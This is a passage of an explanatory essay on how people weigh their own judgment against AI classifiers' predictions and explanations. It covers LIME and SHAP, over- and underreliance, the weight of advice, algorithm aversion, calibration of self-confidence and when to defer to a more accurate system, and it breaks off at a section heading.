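# Trust in one's own judgment and the value of AI explanations

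## Local explanations and the decision they are meant to inform

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as tumours into malignant and benign or product reviews into genuine and fake. In many settings, a person reads its prediction, often with an explanation, and makes the final decision. Researchers in explainable AI, who develop these explanations, hope to help people follow a classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But the person usually already has a view of the case, or could form one in a minute or two, and any explanation comes in addition to that view.

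In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked paid online participants to help a university with a limited tutoring budget identify students who would otherwise drop out, using records of Portuguese students. Student 2309 passed all his exams in the first two semesters, with an average grade of 14.2 in the second. His fees are up to date and he has no debts, but the university was only his third choice and he applied in the second round. A reader who focuses on those last two facts might predict that he will drop out. The classifier predicts that he will graduate. A bar chart next to its prediction shows that the exams and paid fees raise his predicted chance of graduating above the base rate, while the third choice lowers it a little.

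A reader who trusts her own view can dismiss the chart because she has seen the grades and thinks motivation matters more, and one who trusts the classifier can accept its answer without looking at the chart. The explanation can only change the decision of someone who is unsure, and it can change that decision for the worse. It improves the decision only if she also knows enough to tell a good reason from a bad one. How often people are both unsure and knowledgeable enough is an empirical question, and the answer may be that they rarely are.

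The usual hope is that people will be less likely to follow a prediction when the explanation reveals flawed reasoning. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that this leaves out the person's intuition, meaning their beliefs and rules of thumb from knowledge, experience or pattern recognition. A radiologist, for example, knows where to look on an X-ray and may quickly form an opinion about the diagnosis, which the software's output then matches or contradicts. A person's own judgment is the answer they give, or would give, before seeing the system's prediction.

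### How a local explanation works

The classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a student's record, and returns $f(x)$, the probability that the student graduates. Some classifiers, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough to read directly. A neural network or a random forest that pools the votes of a thousand decision trees is too complex for that, so a separate procedure produces the explanation afterwards.

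A global explanation summarises how the model behaves overall, for example that grades matter most across all students. A local explanation gives the reason for one particular prediction. The two can differ considerably, since unpaid fees may matter little across all students but still determine the prediction for one of them. Someone deciding about student 2309 therefore needs a local explanation.

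*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method for producing local explanations. LIME works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME explains the classifier's prediction for one post in five steps.

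1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and the post becomes a string $x'$ of ones, one for each word present. (The classifier may work internally with something far less readable.)
2. Perturb it: make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random. In each copy's string $z'$, a zero marks a missing word.
3. Query the model: run the classifier on every altered text $z$ and record its output $f(z)$.
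4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original post, so that a copy with two words missing counts for more than one with most of its words gone. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a simple linear model $g$, a constant plus one coefficient for each word, to the weighted outputs, and read off the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word pushed the prediction towards the category in question, a negative one that it pushed away.

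Some made-up figures show what comes out. Say the classifier puts the probability of "Atheism" at 0.9 for the full post, 0.5 without the word "Posting", 0.7 without the word "Host" and 0.3 without either. The linear model that fits is 0.3, plus 0.4 if "Posting" is present, plus 0.2 if "Host" is present. Those two coefficients are the explanation. Real classifiers rarely add up so neatly, which is why LIME has to settle for the best fit:

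$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $G$ is the set of candidate linear models, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero up to a limit of $K$ words and to infinity beyond it, because nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of entries. In practice, the program selects $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

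The LIME explanation for one post gave a reason to doubt the newsgroup classifier, despite its 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either religion or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such accidental features and retrained the classifier, it scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). This example shows the case for local explanations at its best, as does a companion test with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Both depend on a reader who can see at a glance that the listed feature is irrelevant, which is much less obvious for Student 2309's third-choice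 application.

$L$ scores an explanation on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model did. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so that the correct features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But no linear model will match a classifier whose output bends sharply near $x$, and deleting patches of a photograph will never reveal that a classifier relies on the sepia tint of the whole image. Even a perfect fit would not show whether the prediction is right, because the formula compares $g$ with $f$ and does not include the truth about the student. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a wrong prediction, and it is up to the reader to notice that the prediction is wrong.

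### Other kinds of explanation

SHAP, the method behind the bar chart in the student task, also gives each feature a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value $\phi_0$, the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the case, and divide up the distance from there to the actual prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

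SHAP finds each feature's contribution by revealing the features one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected prediction. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values and come from the theory of dividing gains in cooperative games. Added to the average prediction, they give the model's prediction for the student, whereas LIME's coefficients, with its default weights, need not sum to the prediction in this way. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is the model's weight for that feature times the difference between the student's value and the average value. If the weight on grades is positive, a grade of 14.2 counts in the student's favour only to the extent that it exceeds the average grade.

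LIME and SHAP both produce feature-based explanations, which score how much each input feature pushed the prediction up or down. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, often with the model's predictions and the true answers. A variant shows prototypes, which are typical members of the predicted category. For student 2309, an example-based explanation might show two earlier students with similar marks and paid-up fees, one of whom dropped out although the classifier had predicted graduation. As Chen and colleagues note, such examples can help people see how the model might make mistakes as well as how it decides. Two cases are a very small sample of the model's past performance, but a bar chart of feature scores for a single prediction includes no past results at all.

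Written explanations put reasons into sentences, but those reasons may not come from the classifier. Spillner and colleagues gave the classifier's feature scores to ChatGPT, which turned them into several paragraphs of prose and added reasons of its own. The text on student 2309, for example, suggests that an unemployment rate of 8.9 at enrolment may have helped him find part-time work, which is ChatGPT's guess at why that number might matter. The explanations in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) had even less connection to the classifier. Participants had to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones, and for one group the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain, in under 50 words, why a given review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The request left out how the classifier reached its prediction. Such text can be very plausible, meaning convincing to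 a person, without being at all faithful to the classifier.

### Right and wrong, person and system

Whether an explanation helped depends on who was right before the person read it. With two possible answers there are four combinations.

| Own judgment | System's prediction | Do they differ? | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | The person keeps the answer | The person abandons a right answer for no reason |
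| Right | Wrong | Yes | The person keeps their own answer | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | The person switches to the system's answer | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | The person comes to doubt both | The shared mistake stands |

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is keeping one's own wrong answer when the system is right. (Spillner and colleagues call these errors overtrust and undertrust.) To prevent both, an explanation has to help people recognize bad predictions and persuade them to accept good ones. An explanation that simply makes people more willing to follow the system will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so average accuracy may rise or fall depending on how often the system is right when they disagree with it.

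Shared mistakes are awkward to classify. The person ends up agreeing with a wrong prediction, but would have given that answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers count such cases and found no agreement. What they call the traditional view looks only at the system's prediction and the final answer, so a shared mistake that stands is overreliance. A newer view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets aside every case in which person and system were both right or both wrong at the outset, and computes two ratios from the rest:

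$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. A design can look helpful under one way of counting and harmful under the other, as the face-matching experiment described below shows.

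### Asking before or after

Both ratios require the person's first answer, which many studies don't collect. In a one-step procedure, participants see the case and the system's prediction together and give a single answer. In a two-step procedure, they answer first, then see the system's prediction, then give a final answer. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call these concurrent and sequential advice. They also describe two variants, one in which the advice comes only on request and one in which it comes after a delay. Decision scientists call the two-step procedure the judge-advisor system.

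In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation. To show they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

A one-step study can measure the accuracy of final decisions and how often people agree with the system when it is right and when it is wrong. It cannot show whether a person who agrees was persuaded or already thought so, so the four combinations reduce to two. A separate group working without advice shows how well people do unaided on average, but not what a given person would have answered in a given case.

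The two-step procedure fills that gap. It yields the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the system's, and researchers can split that rate by who was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the person's own predictions to calculate how accurate an ideal combination of the person's and the system's predictions would have been, and so how much complementary performance (person and system together being more accurate than either alone) was available. To isolate the effect of an explanation, either procedure still needs a prediction-only condition, in which a comparison group sees the system's prediction without an explanation.

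A drawback of asking for a first answer is that it may change the final one. According to *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), making people deliberate before they see advice may reduce overreliance but could also increase underreliance. In 2023, Steyvers and Kumar found mixed evidence on accuracy, with gains in some studies and no overall difference in others.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 86 people judged whether each of 120 pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. They had no advice for a third of the pairs. For another third, they saw the system's verdict, which was correct 92.5% of the time, alongside the photographs. For the rest, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The experiment included no explanations, so it isolates the effect of timing. Final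 accuracy did not differ significantly between the two forms of advice. When people answered first, they accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.12% when they saw the verdict from the start. They also rejected right advice in fewer decisions, 4.01% compared with 5.58%, despite the worry about underreliance.

However, in another 1.92% of decisions the participant's first answer matched a wrong verdict, so no advice appeared and the mistake stood. Answering first looks better than showing the verdict at once if these decisions are not counted as overreliance, but worse if they are, because its total then rises to 2.82%.

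In the same data, participants switched in 43.58% of disagreements overall. When the system was wrong, they kept their right answer 83.85% of the time and switched in only about 16% of cases. When it was right, they switched in about 59%, a figure calculated from the published percentages. Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to a fair degree without any explanation, which the overall switch rate alone does not show.

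The two-step procedure has an official form her own view on student 2309 before she sees the prediction, and then measures how she treats that view. Outside a study, a busy official might never form a view before glancing at the prediction. Spillner and colleagues, who used the procedure themselves, point out that nobody knows how to find out whether people made a first choice without forcing them to make one.

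### Trust is not reliance

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used "trusting a prediction" to mean trusting it enough to act on it. Researchers now mostly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the system's prediction in one's final decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with recorded decisions.

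Raees and Papangelis explain that trust and reliance do not always go together. A person may trust a system highly because it keeps agreeing with them, without ever assessing its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Neither attitude shows whether the person can tell right advice from wrong, so a study in which explanations raised trust has not yet shown that they improved any decisions.

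The review covers 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour and accounted for whether the advice was correct. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps and four used a one-step procedure, with some using both. Thirteen reported overreliance (following bad advice) and only eight reported underreliance (ignoring good advice), so the field has paid more attention to overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, mostly lay people and crowd workers, so their results may not apply in a hospital or a court.

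Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2020 that people's subjective ratings did not predict how well they performed on actual decision tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate link between attitude and reliance. Participants could use the AI's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence, and they filled in a questionnaire about how ready they were to rely on the system. Their scores correlated with how often they followed the advice ($r = 0.425$), which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. The correlation with how often they used the explanations was weaker ($r = 0.26$, about 7%). Participants who used the evidence more tended to report less reliance on the system.

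## How people weigh their own judgment against advice

Psychologists studied how people combine their own opinion with someone else's long before classifiers' predictions came with explanations. Most of their experiments use the two-step procedure, with another person's estimate in place of a system's prediction. People usually move towards the advice, but not very far. A long-standing account is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. If this is correct, explaining the advice should make people give it more weight, even when it is wrong.

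### The weight of advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gave 30 undergraduates 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students later saw each question again, next to their own first estimate and one from another student, and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate of better than average accuracy. Yaniv measured how far they had moved with a ratio that is standard in this field:

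$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a student first guesses that the canal opened in 1905, learns that another student guessed 1830, and settles on 1880. She has moved 25 years out of a possible 75, so the weight she gave the advice is $(1880 - 1905)/(1830 - 1905) = 0.33$. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she averaged the two guesses. The canal opened in 1869. Her first guess was too late and the other student's was too early, so averaging them would have brought her within two years of the correct date.

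The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Their advisers came from the same student population and were at least as accurate, with an average error of 49.6 years against the students' own 56.1. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported the same tendency in three experiments and called it egocentric discounting. Participants responded to the quality of the advice but discounted both good and poor advice. In the first experiment, they saw the correct answer after each question and could compare the adviser's record with their own, but the results were similar to those of the 2004 study.

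Later work confirms that people discount advice, though usually by a little less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference. Moving halfway is the right benchmark only when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that a person who gives an expert's estimate the same weight as their own is still discounting it, because the expert is more accurate on average.

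In Yaniv's experiment, people lost very little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. Even with this discounting, using the advice cut their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. With a numerical estimate, even a small shift in the right direction improves the answer. The best average weight would have been 0.44, and increasing the weight on every question by enough to reach that average would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement.

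A yes-or-no decision offers no such partial benefit. If "drops out" counts as 0 and "graduates" as 1, an official who disagrees with the classifier about a student can only give its prediction a weight of 0, by keeping her answer, or 1, by switching. When they agree, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Her average weight of advice therefore equals her switch rate. If a correct prediction makes her a little less sure that a student will drop out, but she still says that he will, her accuracy doesn't improve.

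People often treat numerical advice as a yes-or-no choice too. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference talk by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reanalysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A group may therefore give advice an average weight of 0.3 even though hardly anyone in it moved 30% of the way towards the advice.

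### Seeing one's own reasons and not the adviser's

Yaniv explains that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A student who guesses 1905 for the canal may remember something about steamships or the British in Egypt, but she doesn't know why the other student guessed 1830. If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can find for it, they will favour their own even when the adviser is just as competent.

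This account predicts that people who know more will discount advice more, since they can recall more evidence for their own answers. The more accurate half of the students did give advice less weight (0.20) than the less accurate half (0.33). In a second experiment with 48 participants, the better-informed half gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate, with the weight falling from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. The less informed half showed no such decline and gave even the most distant advice a weight of 0.49.

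A third experiment, with 76 participants, is closer to the task of someone reading a classifier's prediction. The computer generated advice by adding years to each participant's estimate or subtracting them, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away. Participants gave more weight to the advice that pointed towards the truth. At the middle distance, for example, the better-informed half of participants gave it a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.23 for advice that pointed away. Nobody had told them the correct dates or given them reasons for the advice, so they presumably found support for the better advice in their own memories. People can evidently check advice against what they know without an explanation, though not very well.

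Yaniv considers two rival explanations: that people flatter themselves, and that they feel committed to what they have already said. He rejects both because less informed participants deferred more to advice, and because everyone answered in private and had a financial incentive to be accurate. The argument against self-flattery is not conclusive, since people can admit to knowing little about a subject and still overrate what they do know.

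Trouche and colleagues (2018), cited by Bailey and colleagues, more directly challenge the idea that people discount advice because they have access to the reasons for their own answers. In four experiments, they secretly swapped some answers, so that participants saw their own earlier answer labelled as the adviser's and someone else's labelled as their own. If that were the cause, participants should have favoured their own earlier answer despite its label, since they had reasons for it. Instead, they favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs. Time pressure did not weaken this preference, as it might have if participants were inventing reasons on the spot.

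Trouche and colleagues concluded that people are wary of what others tell them because others may have different interests. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, an online commentary, gives a similar evolutionary account, in which it makes sense to favour one's own beliefs somewhat because communicated information can be misleading. It adds that argument can get around this caution, since a listener can assess a reason without trusting the speaker. An explanation could therefore help on either account, by filling a gap in what the person knows or by giving a suspicious person something to check.

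A feature-based explanation may not make people discount a model's prediction any less. A bar chart shows that paid-up fees raised student 2309's predicted chance of graduating, but the official has to work out for herself why fees should matter. She also still has her own reasons, which the chart doesn't address unless they are among its features. And if the chart's reasons strike her as poor, she should give the prediction less weight than she would have without an explanation. People discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, so the effect of showing them those reasons depends on what the reasons are.

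The two-step procedure may produce some of the discounting it measures, because it asks people for their own answer before they see advice. Yaniv (2012) reports experiments in which some participants could estimate the calories in a food, such as an orange, before seeing other people's estimates. Others saw only the estimates, without knowing what the food was. The second group made more accurate final estimates because they had no opinion of their own to protect, although they were less confident.

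### Trust compared with self-confidence

Engineers studied the same choice by asking when operators leave a machine on automatic. Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control parts of the process manually or leave them to an automatic controller. Operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and otherwise did the job themselves. The paper shares its subject and title with Lee's (1992) University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

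Suppose an operator rates her trust in the automatic controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 8, so she stays on manual. After a bad morning she rates her skill at 6 and switches to automatic, although the controller has not improved. Neither her trust in the controller by itself nor its actual reliability would have predicted the switch.

People may not weigh their own judgment and a machine's evenly. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, cite 2003 work by De Vries and colleagues that found a basic bias towards trusting one's own abilities over the machine's. They also point out that most of this research concerns operators who hand over a whole task, whereas someone who reads a prediction still makes the decision and can reject the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, draw on more recent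 models in which people consider how likely they think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what each outcome is worth to them. For example, a tired official with forty files left may follow a classifier even though she trusts it less than herself.

Lee and Moray's rule also suggests how an explanation could change a decision. Sensible reasons could raise trust in the prediction, and silly ones could lower it. The explanation could also lower self-confidence. For example, an official who sees student 2309's grades at the top of the chart and realizes she forgot to look at them may become less sure of her first answer. Either way, the decision changes only if the explanation closes the gap between the ratings of trust and self-confidence.

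### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants and a statistical model made the same forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts turned out, some saw how human forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's, which in most studies meant their own. Those who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In the airline task, the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

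In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured the weight of advice. In one experiment, 202 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same second estimate. Half believed that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the first of Dietvorst's studies, most participants who had not watched the model also chose it, and only those who had watched it showed the aversion. In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger found something similar with human advisers. People formed an opinion of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Seeing mistakes may therefore explain much of the aversion,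 and people may also hold machines to a higher standard from the start.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like dislike of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

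The question is still open, though another talk at the 2026 symposium where Helmer and colleagues spoke again reported appreciation, and no aversion, for advice from algorithms and from algorithms and people combined. Whether users appreciate a classifier's advice or are averse to it in practice may depend on how soon they learn of its mistakes. An official who flags a student this autumn might wait years to find out whether the student would have graduated. Until then, a strange-looking explanation may be the only sign of error the official gets.

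### People who misjudge their own ability

Comparing trust with self-confidence leads to good decisions only if both are roughly accurate. A person's self-confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure of are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of those same answers will reject advice they ought to take.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people who solved logical reasoning problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to underrely on the system, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment. The researchers tried two remedies. An explanation that picked out the logical parts of the problem behind the system's answer improved neither people's self-assessment nor their reliance. A tutorial that showed where the AI's advice could be wrong helped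 people who had overrated themselves to judge their ability better and rely on the system more appropriately, but it could make reliance worse among those who had underrated themselves.

Ma and colleagues (2024) examined the relationship between well-founded self-confidence and appropriate reliance, then compared three ways of calibrating self-confidence. People had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, treat their confidence as a bet, or look at feedback on how well their past confidence had matched their results. In a final study, calibration improved the joint performance of person and AI and made reliance more rational in some respects, but not all. All three methods address self-confidence, the side of Lee and Moray's comparison that designers of explanations mostly leave alone, and none explains the system's prediction.

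More recent work, however, finds that an AI system can change the self-confidence that people are supposed to compare it with. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that the AI expressed, and stayed shifted after the AI was removed. Real-time feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Advice that matches a person's first opinion can also make existing overconfidence worse, according to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*. The weight of advice cannot measure this effect, because it is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate.

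People can also overestimate their performance when an AI improves it. In the first of two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), which Koch also reviews, 246 people solved problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Those with access to a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Here overestimation went along with using the AI, whereas in the study by He and colleagues it went along with ignoring it. What people overestimate probably matters, because someone who overrates their unaided skill has a reason to reject advice, while someone who overrates the result they reach with an AI has a reason to stop checking it.

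High self-confidence can also be useful. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating generative AI's output. Some explanations may improve self-assessment. Koch reports a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which people judged their own limits better, and delegated better, when explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from theirs. Explaining that difference is harder than listing the features behind a prediction, which may be why the explanations in the 2023 study failed.

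### Does self-confidence or the explanation predict reliance?

Papantonis and Belle studied both in a single experiment. They gave 112 online workers in the United States eight facts about each person, such as occupation, education and weekly hours, and asked whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. The model was right in 75% of the cases, about as often as the participants on their own. To vary participants' self-confidence, the researchers chose half of the profiles to be easy for people and half to be hard. They also mixed cases where the model's confidence was high with cases where it was low.

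The experiment used the two-step procedure, and participants rated their confidence in their first answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the probability the model assigned to it. A third saw both, plus the share of people in each income group that the model correctly identified. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the individual case and one for the model overall.

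After each case, participants rated how much they had relied on the model. Those ratings were 7.8% lower when the participants were confident and 2.4% higher when the model was. The analysis found no overall effect of group. Accuracy improved mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident, and it hardly changed in the reverse case.

The switch rates, which measure behaviour, were 50%, 37%, 45% and 34% in the four groups. Only the last two groups differed solely in whether they got explanations, and the rate fell from 45% to 34% with explanations. If giving reasons made people discount advice less, the rate should have risen. But the experiment had too few disagreements to establish a difference. Participants in the explanation group had also passed a comprehension test, so they may already have been more careful. The fall is weak evidence that explanations reduce reliance,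 and it does not support the idea that they increase it.

Participants who saw explanations learned how the model worked. When asked at the end which feature mattered most for a given profile, 64.3% of them answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. But they were no better than the other groups at spotting wrong predictions.

Two features of the study's design make the effect of self-confidence on reliance less certain. The researchers varied confidence by varying the difficulty of the cases, so confident participants also had easier cases and needed less help. And a person who already agrees with the model may report low reliance only because the prediction changed nothing. In 29% of the cases where person and model agreed, participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. Participants rated their trust 5% higher when they were confident, perhaps because the model agreed with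 them more often on easy cases. Trust and self-confidence can evidently rise together while reliance falls, which one would not expect from Lee and Moray's simple comparison.

He and colleagues also found that self-assessment mattered for reliance and that the explanations they tested did not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer (an odds ratio of 0.58). On this evidence, a person's initial confidence is a better guide to whether they will follow a prediction than the presence of an explanation is. However, no experiment has yet varied the two independently and compared them on one scale, and a better explanation than a bar chart might have a larger effect.

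## When a person should defer to a more accurate system

People tend to keep their own answers when a system disagrees with them. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on which of them is more accurate. Suppose a university official is right 65% of the time about whether a student will drop out, and a classifier is right 75% of the time. They disagree about a student, and the chart next to the classifier's prediction shows a reason she finds silly. The argument for following the classifier anyway has three premises.

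1. The classifier is more accurate than she is on cases of this kind.
2. She cannot tell which of their disagreements are the exceptions, where she is right and the classifier is wrong.
3. She wants to make as many correct decisions as possible.

If all three hold, overriding the classifier will lower her accuracy in the long run, even if its explanations look odd. An odd explanation matters only if it helps her identify the exceptions.

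Philosophers first made the track-record argument about human authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a version for AI systems, called AI Preemptionism. On this view, if a system reliably outperforms you, its output should replace your own reasons, because weighing the two against each other would only bring back some of your errors.

### Who is right when they disagree

With two possible answers, exactly one party to a disagreement is right. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy and $s$ the system's. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the system does just as well on the cases the person gets wrong as on the rest. The system alone is then right with probability $s(1-h)$, and the person alone with probability $h(1-s)$. Together these make up all the disagreements, so

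$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{s(1-h)}{s(1-h) + h(1-s)}$$

This is more than one half when $s(1-h) > h(1-s)$. Multiplying out gives $s - sh > h - sh$, which simplifies to $s > h$. So in a disagreement, the party with the higher overall accuracy is more likely to be right.

For the official and the classifier, $h = 0.65$ and $s = 0.75$. Out of 400 students, they are both right on 195 and both wrong on 35. They disagree on the other 170, and the classifier is right on 105 of those, or 62%. If the official always keeps her own answer, she gets 260 students right, and if she always follows the classifier, she gets 300. Someone who could pick the right side in every disagreement would get 365. Recognising exceptions could therefore help a lot, but overrides only help on average if they are right more than half the time, and overrides chosen at random from the disagreements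 would be right only 38% of the time.

Suppose the official has good reason to be 90% sure about one student. Putting $h = 0.9$ into the formula gives a probability of only 0.25 that the classifier is right, so she should keep her answer. A person with well-calibrated confidence can therefore be right to trust herself over a more accurate system. But if the official is right about only 70% of the students she feels 90% sure of, the classifier's probability of being right rises to 0.56 and she should switch. She should also switch if the students she feels sure about are easy for the classifier too. If it gets 95% of them right, it is right in 68% of those disagreements, even though she is 90% accurate. She therefore needs to compare her accuracy with the classifier's on the cases where she feels sure, rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

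In the official's ordinary disagreements with the classifier, the odds that the classifier is right are 105 to 65, or about 1.6 to 1. A strange-looking explanation should lead her to overrule it only if, among those disagreements, such explanations are more than 1.6 times as common when the classifier is wrong as when it is right, which nobody can tell from a single chart. With a classifier that is 95% accurate, they would have to be more than ten times as common.

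### The record of experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas for about a century. Paul Meehl collected the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells and updates his account. In the earliest study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gathered data on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the point total. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the total. The psychiatrists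 could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method made a prediction for every man.

Later reviews found the same pattern. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 predictions. The mechanical method was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the method and the clinicians were close in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 predictions and found that the statistical method was more accurate in 52% and the clinician in 10%.

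Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition, because of how Meehl set up the comparison. The expert and the formula get the same data, the question has a few fixed answers, and only average accuracy counts. Suppose 100 students have identical recorded data, and 80 of them will graduate. Someone who predicts that all 100 will graduate is right 80 times. Someone who tries to pick out the 20 who will drop out, using only that data, is right about 68 times. Always predicting the most common outcome for a given record gives the highest average accuracy, and a good formula does this.

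### The broken leg

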